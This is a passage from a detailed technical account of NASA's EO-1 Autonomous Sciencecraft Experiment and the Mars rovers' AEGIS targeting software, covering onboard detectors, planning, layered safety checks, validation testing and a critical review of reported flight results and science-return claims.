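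Both versions classified more than 80% of pixels correctly on 50 test images. That figure slightly overstates how well they worked, because 59% of the pixels were land, which is fairly easy to recognise, and only 2% were ice. The specialist's version found half of the ice pixels, and only 53% of the pixels it called ice were ice. The learned version found slightly less of the ice, and only 40% of the pixels it called ice were ice. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels. In one scene, both versions correctly marked small lakes that the expert hadn't labelled as water, and the scoring counted those pixels as errors.

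The position of each image was uncertain too. A timing error of one second shifts a scene by about 7 kilometres, or 230 pixels. Comparing two images pixel by pixel was therefore out of the question, and the team compared shares of the whole patch instead. For the break-up of sea ice, Castano and colleagues published the full rule. ASE reports an event if both of these are true:

(cloud + unclassified) / all pixels < 60%

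(snow + ice) / (snow + ice + water) < 86%

Suppose a patch of 100,000 pixels has 35,000 that are cloudy or unclassified, 5,000 of land, 40,000 of snow or ice and 20,000 of water. Enough of the scene is visible, and snow and ice make up 67% of the 60,000 pixels that are snow, ice or water, so ASE reports a break-up. If only 5,000 of those 60,000 pixels were water, snow and ice would make up 92% and ASE would report nothing. Because the margins are wide, a fair number of misclassified pixels won't change the result.

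This rule detects open water without using an earlier image. Open water is a sign that sea ice is breaking up only if there was ice there before, so a harbour that never freezes would trigger the rule on every pass. The scientists made the rule meaningful by choosing where and when to use it. On 1 December 2004, for example, the learned version found open water off South Georgia, near Antarctica, and EO-1 took another image two days later.

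### How CASPER changed the plan

When a detector reported an event, ASE sent a goal, such as taking another image of the same volcano, to its planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). CASPER worked from a model of the satellite that included the space left on the recorder, the direction the satellite was facing, the power available and the rules for using each instrument.

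A new goal often clashes with something already in the plan. CASPER fixed such conflicts one at a time, a method that its developers call iterative repair. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, describe a case in which new observations need more memory than the recorder has:

1. CASPER finds the conflicts in the plan and picks the one about memory.
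2. It looks up the possible repairs: free some memory, remove an observation or move one.
3. It decides to move an observation, then picks which one and finds it a new start time.
4. It checks the plan again and carries on until no conflicts remain.

Rules of thumb, weighted in advance by the developers, guided each of these picks. The planner's ground version could also improve a plan that already worked, or go back and try different choices. Tran and colleagues removed both features to make the program small enough for flight. CASPER therefore produced a plan that obeyed the rules in its model but was not guaranteed to be the best available.

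Memory also limited how far ahead CASPER could plan. A single observation involved about 78 activities, and a normal week had more than 100 observations. Planning the whole week in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had 32. According to Chien and colleagues, it planned roughly the next six hours in detail and kept only an outline of the rest. Planning this way still took tens of minutes.

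The developers also simplified the satellite's movements. Calculating a turn normally requires knowing which way the satellite is already facing, and people on the ground did these calculations. Rabideau and colleagues explain that EO-1 would always turn back to face straight down after an image. Each turn to a target then began from the same position, so CASPER could reorder the images and still use the values calculated on the ground. This made the satellite turn more than necessary.

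Engineers could usually establish what CASPER had done, but finding out why took more work. Its regular status message, which had room for 248 bytes, included the conflict CASPER had picked, the type of repair and the activity it changed. The alternatives went only into log files, which operators had to request separately. With the regular messages, engineers could replay CASPER's decisions on a copy of the system on Earth, provided they could recreate the same starting conditions.

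### Checks on every command, or nearly every one

SCL carried out the plan. When an activity was due, SCL ran a script of commands, checking the satellite's state before sending each one. For example, the radio had to be in the right mode before a transmission. SCL also made sure that each command wouldn't pull the voltage too low or drain the battery too far. Afterwards, it checked that the command had arrived and, a set time later, that it had taken effect.

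The team made exceptions to the process the design papers describe. JPL reports that data on the satellite's state didn't always reach SCL quickly enough for all of these checks, so the team left out several of them for time-critical commands. SCL then sent those commands much as the original software would have.

SCL's checks also overlapped with CASPER's. This was deliberate, so that one program might catch an error in the other. Chien and colleagues show how the layers worked together against two dangers:

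| Layer | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Sunlight enters the instruments |
|---|---|---|
| People on the ground | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the "on" and "off" commands together, within the time limit | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Times the instruments and switches them off if necessary | Blocks a turn if the covers are open |
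| EO-1's flight software | Shuts the instruments down | Puts the satellite in a safe state |

CASPER and SCL, two of the four layers that could catch a mistake, were not fully independent. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* that the team generated SCL's checks on states and resources automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two programs consistent, but an error in the model could end up in both. SCL could still catch a plan that broke the model's rules or no longer fitted the satellite's actual state, but it was less likely to catch a rule that was itself wrong.

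The flight software in the bottom layer didn't depend on ASE's model being right, because it had its own fault protection and received SCL's commands at the same level as commands from the ground.

Engineers also ran ASE on the recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main computer, which had an identical processor. If ASE crashed or got stuck, the main computer could carry on. ASE could use about half of the recorder processor's computing power. In the early flight tests, the team restarted that processor after each test, which restored the original software.

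Despite this separation, ASE could still send commands to the main computer, so the checks had to catch any bad ones. A crash could also interrupt the recorder and lose an image. All of these layers protected the hardware. The checks would have allowed an image of the wrong volcano, because it would have broken no rule about power, heat or sunlight.

### People prepared the follow-up first

The choice of what to photograph depended much more on what people had uploaded. Scientists picked the targets and detector settings through a web page. The ASE team converted these into goals, tested them on ground computers and passed them to EO-1's operators. People also calculated CASPER's table of overflight times and pointing directions, because ASE couldn't predict the orbit.

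The team also had to upload instructions for the follow-up image, which JPL calls the response scene, before the detector ran. In a typical 2005 scenario, the spacecraft photographed a target, copied the data into memory and ran one detector. If the detector reported an event, the spacecraft photographed the same target at the next opportunity. A scenario could also specify a different place for the follow-up.

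During weekly planning, the team checked that each part of a scenario would fit. If there was no room for the first image, they dropped the scenario. If the response scene would clash with a transmission or overfill the recorder, they kept the first image but cancelled the detector, so ASE had no decision to make.

The ASE team wanted more than this. JPL lists three kinds of instruction that they would have liked to give after a detection:

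- photograph the target on each of the next five passes
- do the same, and run the detector again each time
- keep photographing the target until the event is over.

All three were hard to specify. Five follow-ups would need five response scenes on board, each with a pass time predicted weeks ahead. A prediction made two weeks in advance could be off by a couple of seconds. EO-1 covered about 7 kilometres of ground per second, so a two-second error would shift the image by about 14 kilometres, a quarter of the length of a normal 8-second scene. People also had to book ground stations for transmissions in advance, without knowing whether ASE would need that time for another image.

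For the scenarios that scientists were running in 2005, JPL describes a single, prepared response, and ASE decided whether to use it. The design papers also describe a repeating cycle of detection and response, in which ASE could find a flood and then photograph neighbouring areas on later orbits to see how far the water reached. The software could pass such goals to CASPER.

### The test at Mount Erebus

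For the test of 7 May 2004, for example, JPL's test log lists the target as a night image of Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano with a lava lake at its summit. It lists the heat detector as the trigger and a night image of either Erebus or Stromboli, a volcano in Italy, as the follow-up.

The two possible follow-ups match the general design of these tests, in which EO-1 would photograph the same place again if the analysis justified it and a different place if not. People had chosen both volcanoes, prepared both follow-up images and set the heat threshold. The software had to check whether the first image contained enough heat and select the follow-up accordingly.

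The software found heat at Erebus, and EO-1 then ordered new observations of the volcano for several hours later, Michon Scott reports on NASA's Earth Observatory website. Scientists who later examined the data confirmed that the heat was real. JPL logged the test as a success. It was one of five retargeting tests that ASE had to pass that spring.

The test is good evidence that the whole chain worked in orbit, from the first image to the detection, the new plan and the second image. It is much weaker evidence that the detector could tell active volcanoes from quiet ones. Scott says the team chose Erebus because it had a reliable lava lake, which had been active since 1972. A faulty detector that reported heat in every image would also have passed. The team could also have scheduled both images in advance.

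In *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano*, JPL's 2004 press release about the test, Steve Chien, who led the software work, called ASE "a giant leap toward a thinking spacecraft" and said it could capture brief events that scientists would otherwise miss. Capturing such events was the system's purpose and a fair reason to build it, but the test couldn't demonstrate that ability because the lava lake it observed was more than thirty years old. In the test, the software chose between two volcanoes using a rule that people had written.

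### Deciding what to send home

ASE could also use a detection to decide what to do with the image it already had, which the team called data editing. The simplest form was to send a summary before the full image or instead of it. Summaries were limited to 20 kilobytes because that was the most the operators could guarantee to send at every radio contact.

The heat detector's summary was a map of the hot and extreme pixels, with their brightness in 12 bands if the scientists wanted it. This usually worked well because volcanoes fill few pixels. If a large eruption produced more of these pixels than the summary could hold, ASE sent only the first ones on the list. Chien and colleagues don't describe any sorting by temperature, so the hottest part of a big eruption could be missing. ASE could also send a compressed single-band image, which gave scientists a rough view of the whole patch.

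A summary contains only the pixels the detector picked out, so scientists can check whether those pixels look like lava but can't search the rest of the scene for lava the detector missed. They can request the full image only until ASE deletes it from the recorder.

Space on the recorder was short, so JPL planned to make room for better images by deleting scenes with too much cloud and volcano images with no new activity. JPL notes that cloud hides more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any time.

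Mistaken deletions are harder to discover than mistakes about follow-ups. If ASE orders a follow-up by mistake, it wastes an observation, but scientists receive both images and can see what went wrong. If it misses an event, they lose the follow-up but may still find the event in the first image. If it deletes an image by mistake, they lose both the image and the best evidence of the mistake. For example, if the cloud detector mistook bright snow for cloud, ASE could repeatedly delete snow scenes, and scientists couldn't detect the problem from the images that reached Earth.

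The status data would still show that ASE had deleted an image and why. That could reveal a suspicious pattern, such as a detector that rejects every image of the same mountain. But people needed the image itself to judge whether any one rejection was right, so the team used dummy deletions in the cloud tests.

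## Tests before routine use

Before relying on ASE or AEGIS, the teams checked that each system behaved as described in its design papers, using simulators, archived images, test hardware on Earth and short trials in flight.

Cichy, Chien and colleagues explain in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that the ASE team had little time and money for testing. They decided early to focus on whether the software commanded EO-1 safely, since they could tolerate a missed image but not a damaged satellite. The ground tests are therefore good evidence that ASE obeyed its limits, but much weaker evidence that it chose worthwhile images. The rover tests did evaluate the software's choices, though mostly by checking whether a target was a rock at all.

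### Far too many cases

Engineers normally test a sequence of commands by running it on a copy of the spacecraft's computer before they send it. They couldn't do this for ASE, because CASPER generated the sequences in orbit. Instead, they had to test the software on a sample of the situations it might face.

JPL describes each situation with 38 parameters. Of these, 22 give the satellite's state at the start, such as whether an instrument's cover is open. The other 16 describe the job, such as how many images scientists want and when a ground station comes into view. Even with only two values for each parameter, one normal and one faulty, the number of combinations is:

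2³⁸ = 274,877,906,944

Each run simulated a week of operations and took about two hours, so running every combination on one computer would have taken about 63 million years. Cichy and colleagues count 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, because they list 14 job parameters instead of 16.

The team limited testing to five values of each parameter: the normal value, the two ends of the acceptable range, and an extreme on either side. In an example from Cichy and colleagues, the normal length of an image is 8 seconds, the acceptable range is 5 seconds either way, and the extremes are 0 and 60 seconds. The five values would be 0, 3, 8, 13 and 60 seconds.

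The simplest tests change one parameter at a time and keep the rest normal. Each parameter has four values besides the normal one, which gives:

4 × 38 + 1 = 153 tests

If one of these tests fails, engineers know which parameter to look at. But some faults appear only when two parameters interact. A long image might fit on an empty recorder, for instance, but not on a nearly full one. There are 703 ways to pick two parameters out of 38, and each pair has 25 combinations of values:

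(38 × 37 / 2) × (5 × 5) = 703 × 25 = 17,575

This was still too many. The team had two months for testing and expected to spend two-thirds of that time studying results and repeating old tests after each change to the software. That left time for about 2,400 runs.

Each run sets all 38 parameters, so it tests one combination of values for each of the 703 pairs. If no run repeated a combination, 25 runs would be enough. Some repetition is hard to avoid, but in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues expected an established method of combining test cases to keep the number of runs below 100. The testers of Remote Agent, an earlier onboard planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, had used the same method.

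It isn't clear that the ASE team ever ran these tests. The plan Chien and colleagues wrote in 2003 included single-parameter and paired tests, but the 2004 paper by Cichy and colleagues describes a set of standard scenarios instead. JPL's 2005 report repeats parts of the plan almost word for word, some still in the future tense, so it is a poor guide to which tests the team ran. Even a full set of paired tests could miss a fault that needs three unusual conditions at once.

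### Random cases and surprises

The standard scenarios followed EO-1's usual routine of taking up to five images, sending the data to Earth and clearing the recorder. Engineers knew this routine well, so they could easily trace the cause of anything odd.

The team also generated random cases to test points between the five fixed values. A program drew each value from a bell curve centred on the normal value, with a spread that put about 95% of draws within the acceptable range. For the image lengths above, most draws would fall between 3 and 13 seconds. The team could also shift the curves to produce more unusual or extreme values.

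In other tests, conditions changed while ASE was running. The simulator could return a slightly different result from the one CASPER expected. It could also change any parameter without warning, to imitate a fault or another event that CASPER's model didn't include. ASE then had to detect the change and revise its plan.

### Checking the results

On the faster computers, the simulator checked each run for crashes and broken rules about timing, equipment states and resources. The rules came from CASPER's own model, so the simulator could detect when CASPER broke a rule but not when the rule itself was wrong.

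The team therefore built a separate safety monitor, whose developers had no knowledge of CASPER's or SCL's models. It read only the commands that ASE issued and compared them with the limits from the satellite's safety review. This made it a more independent check, although it could still have missed a hazard that the review had overlooked.

The team also asked CASPER to plan images that EO-1 had already taken, and compared its commands with those that people had sent at the time. If two commands came in a different order, the model might have been missing a constraint. Engineers then fed the satellite's recorded responses back into ASE to check the timing.

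Cichy and colleagues report how long each new version had to run without an identified failure before the team cleared it for flight:

| Test system | Resemblance to EO-1 | Simulated operation without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Different processor and operating system | 1 year |
| Single-board computers | Same operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | Same flight software and type of processor | 1 week |

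In the first six months of testing, ASE ran for more than six simulated years. Most of that simulated time was on workstations, the least realistic test machines, because they were plentiful and could run faster than real time. Workstation tests could reveal mistakes in the model but not timing problems. The testbeds that could reveal timing problems ran no faster than the satellite.

### What the simulators left out

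Even the best testbeds had no real instruments, solid-state recorder or radio transceiver. Software simulated these parts, but only as accurately as the engineers' assumptions allowed.

During the first flights, EO-1's instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after ASE sent it, a delay the simulated instruments had not shown. Recording an image normally took only 8 seconds, so the team changed SCL's model to send the command earlier.

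The team also had to guess how long the detectors would take to run, because it had tried them on workstations, which JPL describes as several orders of magnitude faster than the flight processor, and the testbed had no recorder to supply real images. After the first flights, engineers replaced the guesses in CASPER's model with measured times. Other gaps between ground testing and flight conditions caused some of the faults that later interrupted operations.

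The testbed could also produce problems that the satellite didn't have. In several ground tests, EO-1's main computer restarted when ASE ordered a radio transmission, even though ASE's commands matched the ones people normally sent. This restart had never happened in orbit. Engineers eventually reproduced it with ordinary ground commands and concluded that the testbed had caused it, and the transmission worked in flight.

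### Handing over the satellite

Under the 2003 plan, ASE would gain control in stages. SCL would first run on the satellite with its commands blocked, so that people on the ground could inspect them. EO-1 would then carry out plans that CASPER had made on Earth. After that, both programs would run on board in "shadow" mode, producing commands that the satellite would not carry out. If those commands looked right, ASE would take control in July 2003.

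The handover took about six months longer. SCL ran on board in May 2003, and EO-1 carried out four plans made on Earth in July and August. In October CASPER opened and closed Hyperion's covers and took a calibration image. On 19 November it tried to take an ordinary image, but the recorder's processor restarted during the attempt. It first succeeded on 8 January 2004. JPL's test log has no entry for shadow mode, so the team may have dropped that stage or combined it with another.

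### Twenty experiments in eleven runs

The ASE team had signed an agreement with the NASA project that oversaw the experiment, setting out what counted as success. ASE had to do each of four things five times:

- plan and take an image
- plan and carry out a transmission to Earth
- keep or discard data according to a detector's result
- choose a follow-up image according to a detector's result, at least once within 48 hours.

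These 20 experiments took only eleven successful runs, because most runs counted twice. In each of five runs in January, for example, ASE took an image and also transmitted it. Choosing a follow-up, which JPL calls retargeting, proved harder. The log records eight attempts:

| Date in 2004 | First image | Planned follow-up | Retargeting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Great Sand Dunes | Port-au-Prince | Success |
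| 25 March | Lake Mendota | Great Sand Dunes | Failure: completely cloudy image |
| 1 April | Prudhoe Bay | Barrow Lake | Failure: copying of bands timed out |
| 7 April | Stromboli at night | Stromboli at night or Kokee | Failure: processor restarted |
| 29 April | Resolute Bay | Ward Hunt Ice Shelf | Success |
| 7 May | Erebus at night | Erebus or Stromboli at night | Success |
| 12 May | Lake Monona | Lake Monona | Success |
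| 14 May | Erebus at night | Erebus by day | Success |

JPL's report is inconsistent about these results. Its summary table lists 25 March as a retargeting success and leaves out 14 May, but its log records a failure on 25 March and the fifth success on 14 May. The log is more convincing because it explains the failure and keeps a running total that reaches 100% only on 14 May. Both versions give five successes, so the overall result doesn't change, but the summary table omits a failed attempt.

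That failure was also mild. Cloud hid the lake from the ice detector, so not ordering a follow-up was arguably correct. The failures on 1 and 7 April, by contrast, were software faults.

The sources also give different dates for ASE's first response to a detection. The log gives 17 March, when the cloud detector triggered the change of target. Cichy and colleagues give April, perhaps because they didn't count a response to cloud. The team's later *Lessons Learned* paper gives January, but the log for that month shows only planned images and transmissions.

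### Passing without being right

The agreement required ASE to act on a detector's result, but didn't require the detector to be right about a difficult scene. On 25 March, for example, ASE also ran the heat detector on the image of Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin. It found no hot spots, and JPL counted this as a success for data editing. The run showed that ASE could act on a negative result, but a cloud-covered lake was an easy test for a volcano detector.

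For Resolute Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, the log lists the heat detector a second time with the note "force retarget". This suggests that the team had arranged for a follow-up whatever the ice detector found. If so, the test was a sensible way to check the planner, but its success is weak evidence about the detector. The Erebus test of 7 May had a similar weakness, because the team already knew that the volcano was hot.

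In the cloud tests, a dummy step replaced deletion, so every image remained available for checking. ASE ran the detector and recorded its decision, EO-1 sent both the image and the decision to Earth, and the team cleared the recorder only afterwards.

However, the dummy step left the deletion itself untested. All five data-editing successes are logged as file deletions based on the heat detector, but JPL doesn't say whether those runs also used the dummy step.

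### Testing rock finders on old pictures

The rover developers had a large supply of real pictures from Mars on which they could count the software's good and bad choices. In *Automated Target Selection for Opportunistic Rover Science*, Castano, Estlin and colleagues tested a rock finder on 65 images from a full-circle panorama taken by Spirit, Opportunity's twin. The rock finder belonged to OASIS, the research system from which JPL later developed AEGIS, so the results don't directly measure the flight version's performance.

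The software chose up to five points in each image, 285 in all, and 257 of them were on rocks. The paper gives the success rate as 92%, but the counts give:

257 / 285 = 90%

The 92% figure might be an average of the rates for each image, which can differ from the overall rate of 90% when some images have fewer points. Rocks covered 12% of the scene, so about 34 of 285 random points would have landed on rock. The software hit rock about 7.5 times as often as that. The paper says nearly nine times, which is more than either 90% or 92% would give.

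Of the rock finder's 28 misses, 16 were on the rover's own wheel tracks and seven were on shadows beside rocks. Tracks, like rocks, have sharp edges and differ in brightness from the soil around them. AEGIS later made the same error with wheel tracks on Opportunity.

Castano and colleagues compared the software with two simpler methods. One used a brightness cut-off, which the researchers chose separately for each image using hand-drawn rock outlines. On average, 76% of the pixels it selected in an image were rock, but only 28% of all the pixels it selected across the images were rock. The other method sorted pixels into two groups by colour. In the ten images tried, an average of 38% of the pixels it labelled as rock were rock.

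These comparisons favour the rock finder because it had to choose only its five best points, while the simpler methods labelled every pixel that met their rule. A fairer test would have compared five points from each method. The comparison with random points is more useful because blind targeting was the rover team's real alternative after a drive.

The test also counted any rock as a success, even one a geologist would not have wanted to measure, and all 65 images came from one place. The result is good evidence that the software could tell rocks from soil at that site, but it gives no success rate for bedrock, dunes or a field of dark boulders.

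### The pictures used to tune Opportunity's software

To test the version of AEGIS on Opportunity, Estlin and colleagues collected 246 navigation-camera images from both Spirit and Opportunity. They included many kinds of ground, such as dunes, craters, loose stones and outcrop, because they wouldn't be able to change some settings after sending the software to Mars. They ran AEGIS on the images and adjusted it until they were satisfied with its performance on each one.

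The developers then fixed the settings and saved the results. An automatic test ran AEGIS on the same images every night and compared its output with the saved results, so if a change to the code altered the output, the developers would find out the next day. Running the same tests on simulators of the rover's electronics exposed subtle differences between types of hardware.

This was a good way to prevent accidental changes, but it couldn't measure how well AEGIS would do on new terrain, because the developers had tuned it on the same images. To measure that, they would have needed to count its mistakes on images they hadn't used for tuning, and the paper describes no such test. Because the images were varied, the settings were less likely to suit only one kind of ground, but AEGIS could still have done poorly on ground unlike any in the images.

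The developers also wrote 348 small tests of individual functions. Whenever they found a bug, they wrote a test that failed because of it, fixed the bug, and kept the test in case the bug came back. They held three code reviews, which included engineers who knew little about AEGIS or the rover.

### Rovers on Earth

Archived pictures can't show whether a camera turns to the right place, so the developers also used rovers on Earth. Castano and colleagues ran OASIS on rover hardware in the Mars Yard, JPL's outdoor test area. Unlike AEGIS, OASIS could also drive the rover to a rock it had found. Their paper reports success but gives no counts. In another early test there, Estlin and colleagues had a research rover called FIDO look for pale rocks, and their paper shows one it found. This shows the method could work on a moving machine, but not how often it did.

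The tests for Opportunity were more systematic. Engineers ran AEGIS on a full-size engineering rover in a large indoor sandbox, with commands like those the operators used every day. They gave it unsuitable settings, reduced its memory and interrupted it partway through. AEGIS had to finish correctly or stop without harming the rover. A review board examined the plans and results before approving the upload.

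*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perseverance's team reused some of the test work from Curiosity and added new tests, both in software and on the Vehicle System Testbed, a near-complete copy of the rover's hardware. The paper doesn't list individual tests or their results. It also doesn't say whether engineers made AEGIS choose an unsafe target on the testbed to see if the flight software would block it. AEGIS has never triggered that protection on Mars.

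### Staged use on Mars

On Mars, each team started with short trials. Francis and colleagues reported in early 2016 that Curiosity's planned trials had succeeded, both in choosing rocks in navigation pictures and in correcting the aim in close-up ones. On sol 1184, AEGIS found small features in a close-up picture, and ChemCam measured the two it ranked highest. On sol 1187, AEGIS chose two rocks in a navigation picture, and ChemCam measured them. The science team began routine use in May 2016, about seven months after engineers installed the software.

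Perseverance's team also limited what operators could change at first:

| Sol | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 383 to 442 | March to May 2022 | Tests on Mars |
| 449 | 24 May 2022 | First use by the operations team, with standard settings |
| 698 | 2 February 2023 | First use of adjustable settings |

Standard settings made the early runs easier to predict and review, but they meant that for 249 sols the team couldn't adapt AEGIS's preferences to the rocks ahead. The team could use tests on Earth to check that AEGIS applied those preferences correctly and kept the laser away from the rover, but not to find out whether pale patches were bedrock in places the rover hadn't yet reached.

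## Flight results from EO-1

ASE passed its final acceptance test in May 2004. The team expected to fly it until about spring 2005, but EO-1's operators adopted it as their main planning and control system in November 2004 and used it until the mission ended in 2017. This long service is good evidence that onboard software could run a satellite from day to day, but much weaker evidence that ASE chose good targets, because JPL's final count has only one positive detection for every 261 images.

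### Counting ASE's images

The team published running totals several times. The earliest totals below come from Chien and colleagues and from JPL's validation report, whose counts start at the end of the acceptance tests. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, gives numbers for 2006, and Sherwood and colleagues updated some of them in 2007. The final totals are on JPL's project page.

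| Date | Images | Detector runs and responses | Images after outside alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | over 1,500 | not given | not given |
| August 2005 | over 2,700 | 300 retargetings, 107 data edits | not given |
| 2006 | over 4,000 | over 400 "closed-loop" runs | over 700 |
| 2007 | over 11,000 | over 1,500 "closed-loop" runs | over 500 |
| End of mission | 67,104 | 1,470 scenarios, 257 positive triggers | 5,971 |

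The table includes every image that ASE planned and commanded. Once ASE ran EO-1 full time, that meant nearly every image the satellite took, including those of places a scientist had picked weeks earlier. The first column therefore measures how much work ASE did, and only the detector counts are relevant to its choices.

Those counts are inconsistent. JPL reported 300 retargetings by 2005 but only 257 positive triggers in its final list. One possible reason is that a retargeting could also follow a negative result. In JPL's standard example, EO-1 photographs Mount Etna and moves on to the next place on its list if the detector finds no fresh lava. The 1,500 closed-loop runs reported in 2007 may include every scenario that ran, whatever the detector found, which would bring them close to the 1,470 in the final list. But then scientists would have run almost no detectors in the mission's last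 ten years, so the final list may also leave some runs out. Some of the 2007 paper's numbers were probably already out of date when it was published, since it gives fewer images from outside alerts than the 2006 paper and fewer EO-1 images since launch (24,000 against 27,000).

The final list is the best guide to how often a detection changed anything, because it separates scenarios that ran from scenarios in which the detector reported an event:

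1,470 / 67,104 = 2.2% of images had a detection scenario

257 / 67,104 = 0.4% led to a positive trigger

The August 2005 numbers give a much higher share, 11% (300 retargetings to 2,700 images), though even by that count about nine in ten images were not prompted by an onboard detection. At the time, the team was still trying to show what ASE could do, so it may have run detectors more often than in later years.

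The total number of images is also in some doubt. Cosmos Observatory (2017) gives 180,000 for the whole mission, but that includes three years before ASE and may count images from EO-1's different instruments separately. JPL's figure of 67,104 fits ASE's years of service better, because it averages 97 images a week over about 13 years, and the team planned for about 100.

Scientists ran about two detection scenarios a week and got about 20 positive triggers a year. Detection scenarios were harder to schedule than single images, and EO-1 also had other customers. USGS's *Earth Observing 1 (EO-1)* describes the extended mission's purpose as collecting images that users requested. Most of those users already knew which place they wanted.

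ASE stopped operating only because EO-1 was retired. The satellite had run out of fuel, and Spaceflight Now's *Pioneering Earth observation satellite retired by NASA* reports that its orbit had drifted too far from the best position to correct. USGS had announced 22 February 2017 as the closing date, but NASA gives 30 March as the date of the final power-off. According to NASA's end-of-mission review, the satellite should re-enter the atmosphere in about 2056.

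### Volcanoes, ice and floods

JPL paid several science teams to help develop and use ASE. It wanted their advice and hoped they would recommend the software to their colleagues. Ashley Davies of JPL was the experiment's lead scientist and worked on volcanoes. Scientists at Arizona State University worked on ice, and scientists at the University of Arizona worked on floods.

The detectors reported an event in 257 of 1,470 scenarios, or 17%. This rate doesn't measure their accuracy, because some of the 257 reports may have been false alarms, and the detectors may have missed eruptions or floods in some of the other 1,213 scenarios. Scientists would have to check full images from both groups, and JPL's totals don't include such a check. Most of the published examples describe a single place where a detector worked.

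Sherwood and colleagues show a Hyperion image of the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea from 24 January 2004. They set the detector's map of hot pixels beside the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory's map of active lava, a useful check because the observatory's map didn't depend on Hyperion. JPL's log of flight tests has no entry for that day, however, so the team may have run the detector on the ground.

In a 2004 announcement that SpaceNews carried, Davies said the team could monitor many more volcanoes because ASE would look only at the active ones. But the heat detector needed a Hyperion image to determine whether a volcano was active, so EO-1 still had to image each volcano once, and the software could only avoid a second image of the quiet ones.

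The ice team followed lakes as well as the sea. At Round Lake in Minnesota, it used the detector's pixel counts to work out:

ice / (ice + water)

The result rises towards 1 as the lake freezes and falls towards 0 as it thaws. A lake suits this method because scientists know where its shore is and roughly when it should freeze, so they can spot an obviously wrong result.

Chien and colleagues report that the machine-learned ice detector outperformed the specialist's version and replaced it in routine use. But in the test on 50 labelled images, the learned version was slightly worse at finding ice. It could still have been better overall, since the rules for follow-ups also depended on snow, water and cloud. Its adoption therefore isn't evidence that ASE became better at recognising ice.

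One of JPL's ice examples, in the validation report, is a pair of images taken a week apart in April 2002, between which the ice visibly changed. ASE wasn't on board until 2003, so the team must have analysed these images on the ground, and the example isn't a flight result. The report gives the location as Antarctica in the text but Alaska in the caption.

The main flood example is the Diamantina River in Australia. The first image shows a dry riverbed, one taken two weeks later shows a large flood, and two more show the water receding. The detector's maps clearly track these changes, so it could separate water from land in a broad, open landscape. Chien and colleagues call the images ASE data but don't say whether an onboard detection prompted any of them. A routine imaging schedule could have produced the same series.

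Chien and colleagues also describe how ASE might take one image of a dry riverbed every 16 days, then switch to five in the same period when it detected a flood. JPL lists repeated follow-ups among the things the team wanted but found hard to schedule, so this example is better read as a goal than as a flight result.

Cloud probably caused many misses in all three campaigns, and smoke may have caused more in the flood campaign. Even a perfect detector couldn't have seen a flood under cloud, so a scenario without a detection is poor evidence that nothing happened.

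The team also tried detectors that depended less on a scientist's description of the target. JPL's 2019 retrospective poster, *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, shows mineral maps that ASE made on board in September 2011 of Cuprite, a much-studied site in Nevada. The maps identified several of the minerals that specialists had mapped there, along with one signal that the poster labels spurious. The onboard processor was too slow for routine use of this method. Another program searched scenes for anything unusual and picked out buildings in rural Thailand. That is a reasonable result for such a search, but it also shows why people would want to check the program's findings before using them to aim a satellite.

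### How soon EO-1 could look again

JPL states that ASE cut the time to react to an event from several days to several hours. The analysis and replanning took hours at most, but ASE couldn't shorten the wait for the next pass.

Sherwood and colleagues give 5 passes in every 16 days for places between the equator and 45 degrees latitude, and 16 passes at the poles. The average gaps are:

16 / 5 = 3.2 days, and 16 / 16 = 1 day

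A follow-up within hours was therefore realistic at Mount Erebus, in Antarctica, but unusual for a volcano in the tropics. Over most inhabited land, ASE helped by letting EO-1 use the next pass, which people might have missed because they took too long to change the plan. This is useful for a flood that lasts two weeks but of little use for an eruption that lasts a day.

### The hundredfold claim

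JPL's boldest claim is that ASE raised EO-1's science return more than a hundredfold. The claim rests on these data volumes from the validation report:

| Campaign | Acquired | Returned by ASE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 MB | 294 MB | 115 |
| Ice | 38,100 MB | 304 MB | 125 |
| Floods | 25,500 MB | 239 MB | 107 |
| Total | 97,350 MB | 837 MB | 116 |

Sherwood and colleagues define science return as the number of events captured per megabyte sent to Earth. But JPL's table doesn't count events. Its ratio equals the gain in events per megabyte only if the 837 MB contained every event that was in the 97,350 MB. Suppose that it contained only a share f of them. Then:

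gain = (f × events / 837) ÷ (events / 97,350) = 116 × f

The gain would be 58 if the detectors kept half of the events, and 11.6 if they missed nine out of ten. Both figures exceed the project's original goal of tenfold, so even very poor detectors could have met it, as long as they sent back very little data.

It is also unclear what the 837 MB consisted of. It must have included something larger than ASE's summaries, which were at most 20 kilobytes each. More than 40,000 of them would have fit in 837 MB, and ASE had taken only about 2,700 images by then. The saving of 96,513 MB may include data that EO-1 could have left out but sent anyway, since JPL's list of steps for a retargeting test includes sending the full image to Earth after a small version.

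The developers had a sensible case for sending short summaries. The few hot pixels in an image are enough to show a scientist where the lava is and how brightly it glows, and Chien and colleagues estimate that sending only those pixels cuts the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The summary could also arrive days before the full image, and someone watching a dangerous volcano may find a few early pixels more useful than a complete image that arrives later.

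The case for onboard selection is even stronger for spacecraft at other planets. Sherwood and colleagues note that a heat-sensing camera on NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter was switched on almost all the time, but the mission could collect only 5% of the camera's data because the radio link was slow. On the Mars rovers of the time, only 10 to 25% of the pictures taken to look for clouds had any clouds in them. In both cases, better selection would give scientists useful observations they would otherwise never receive.

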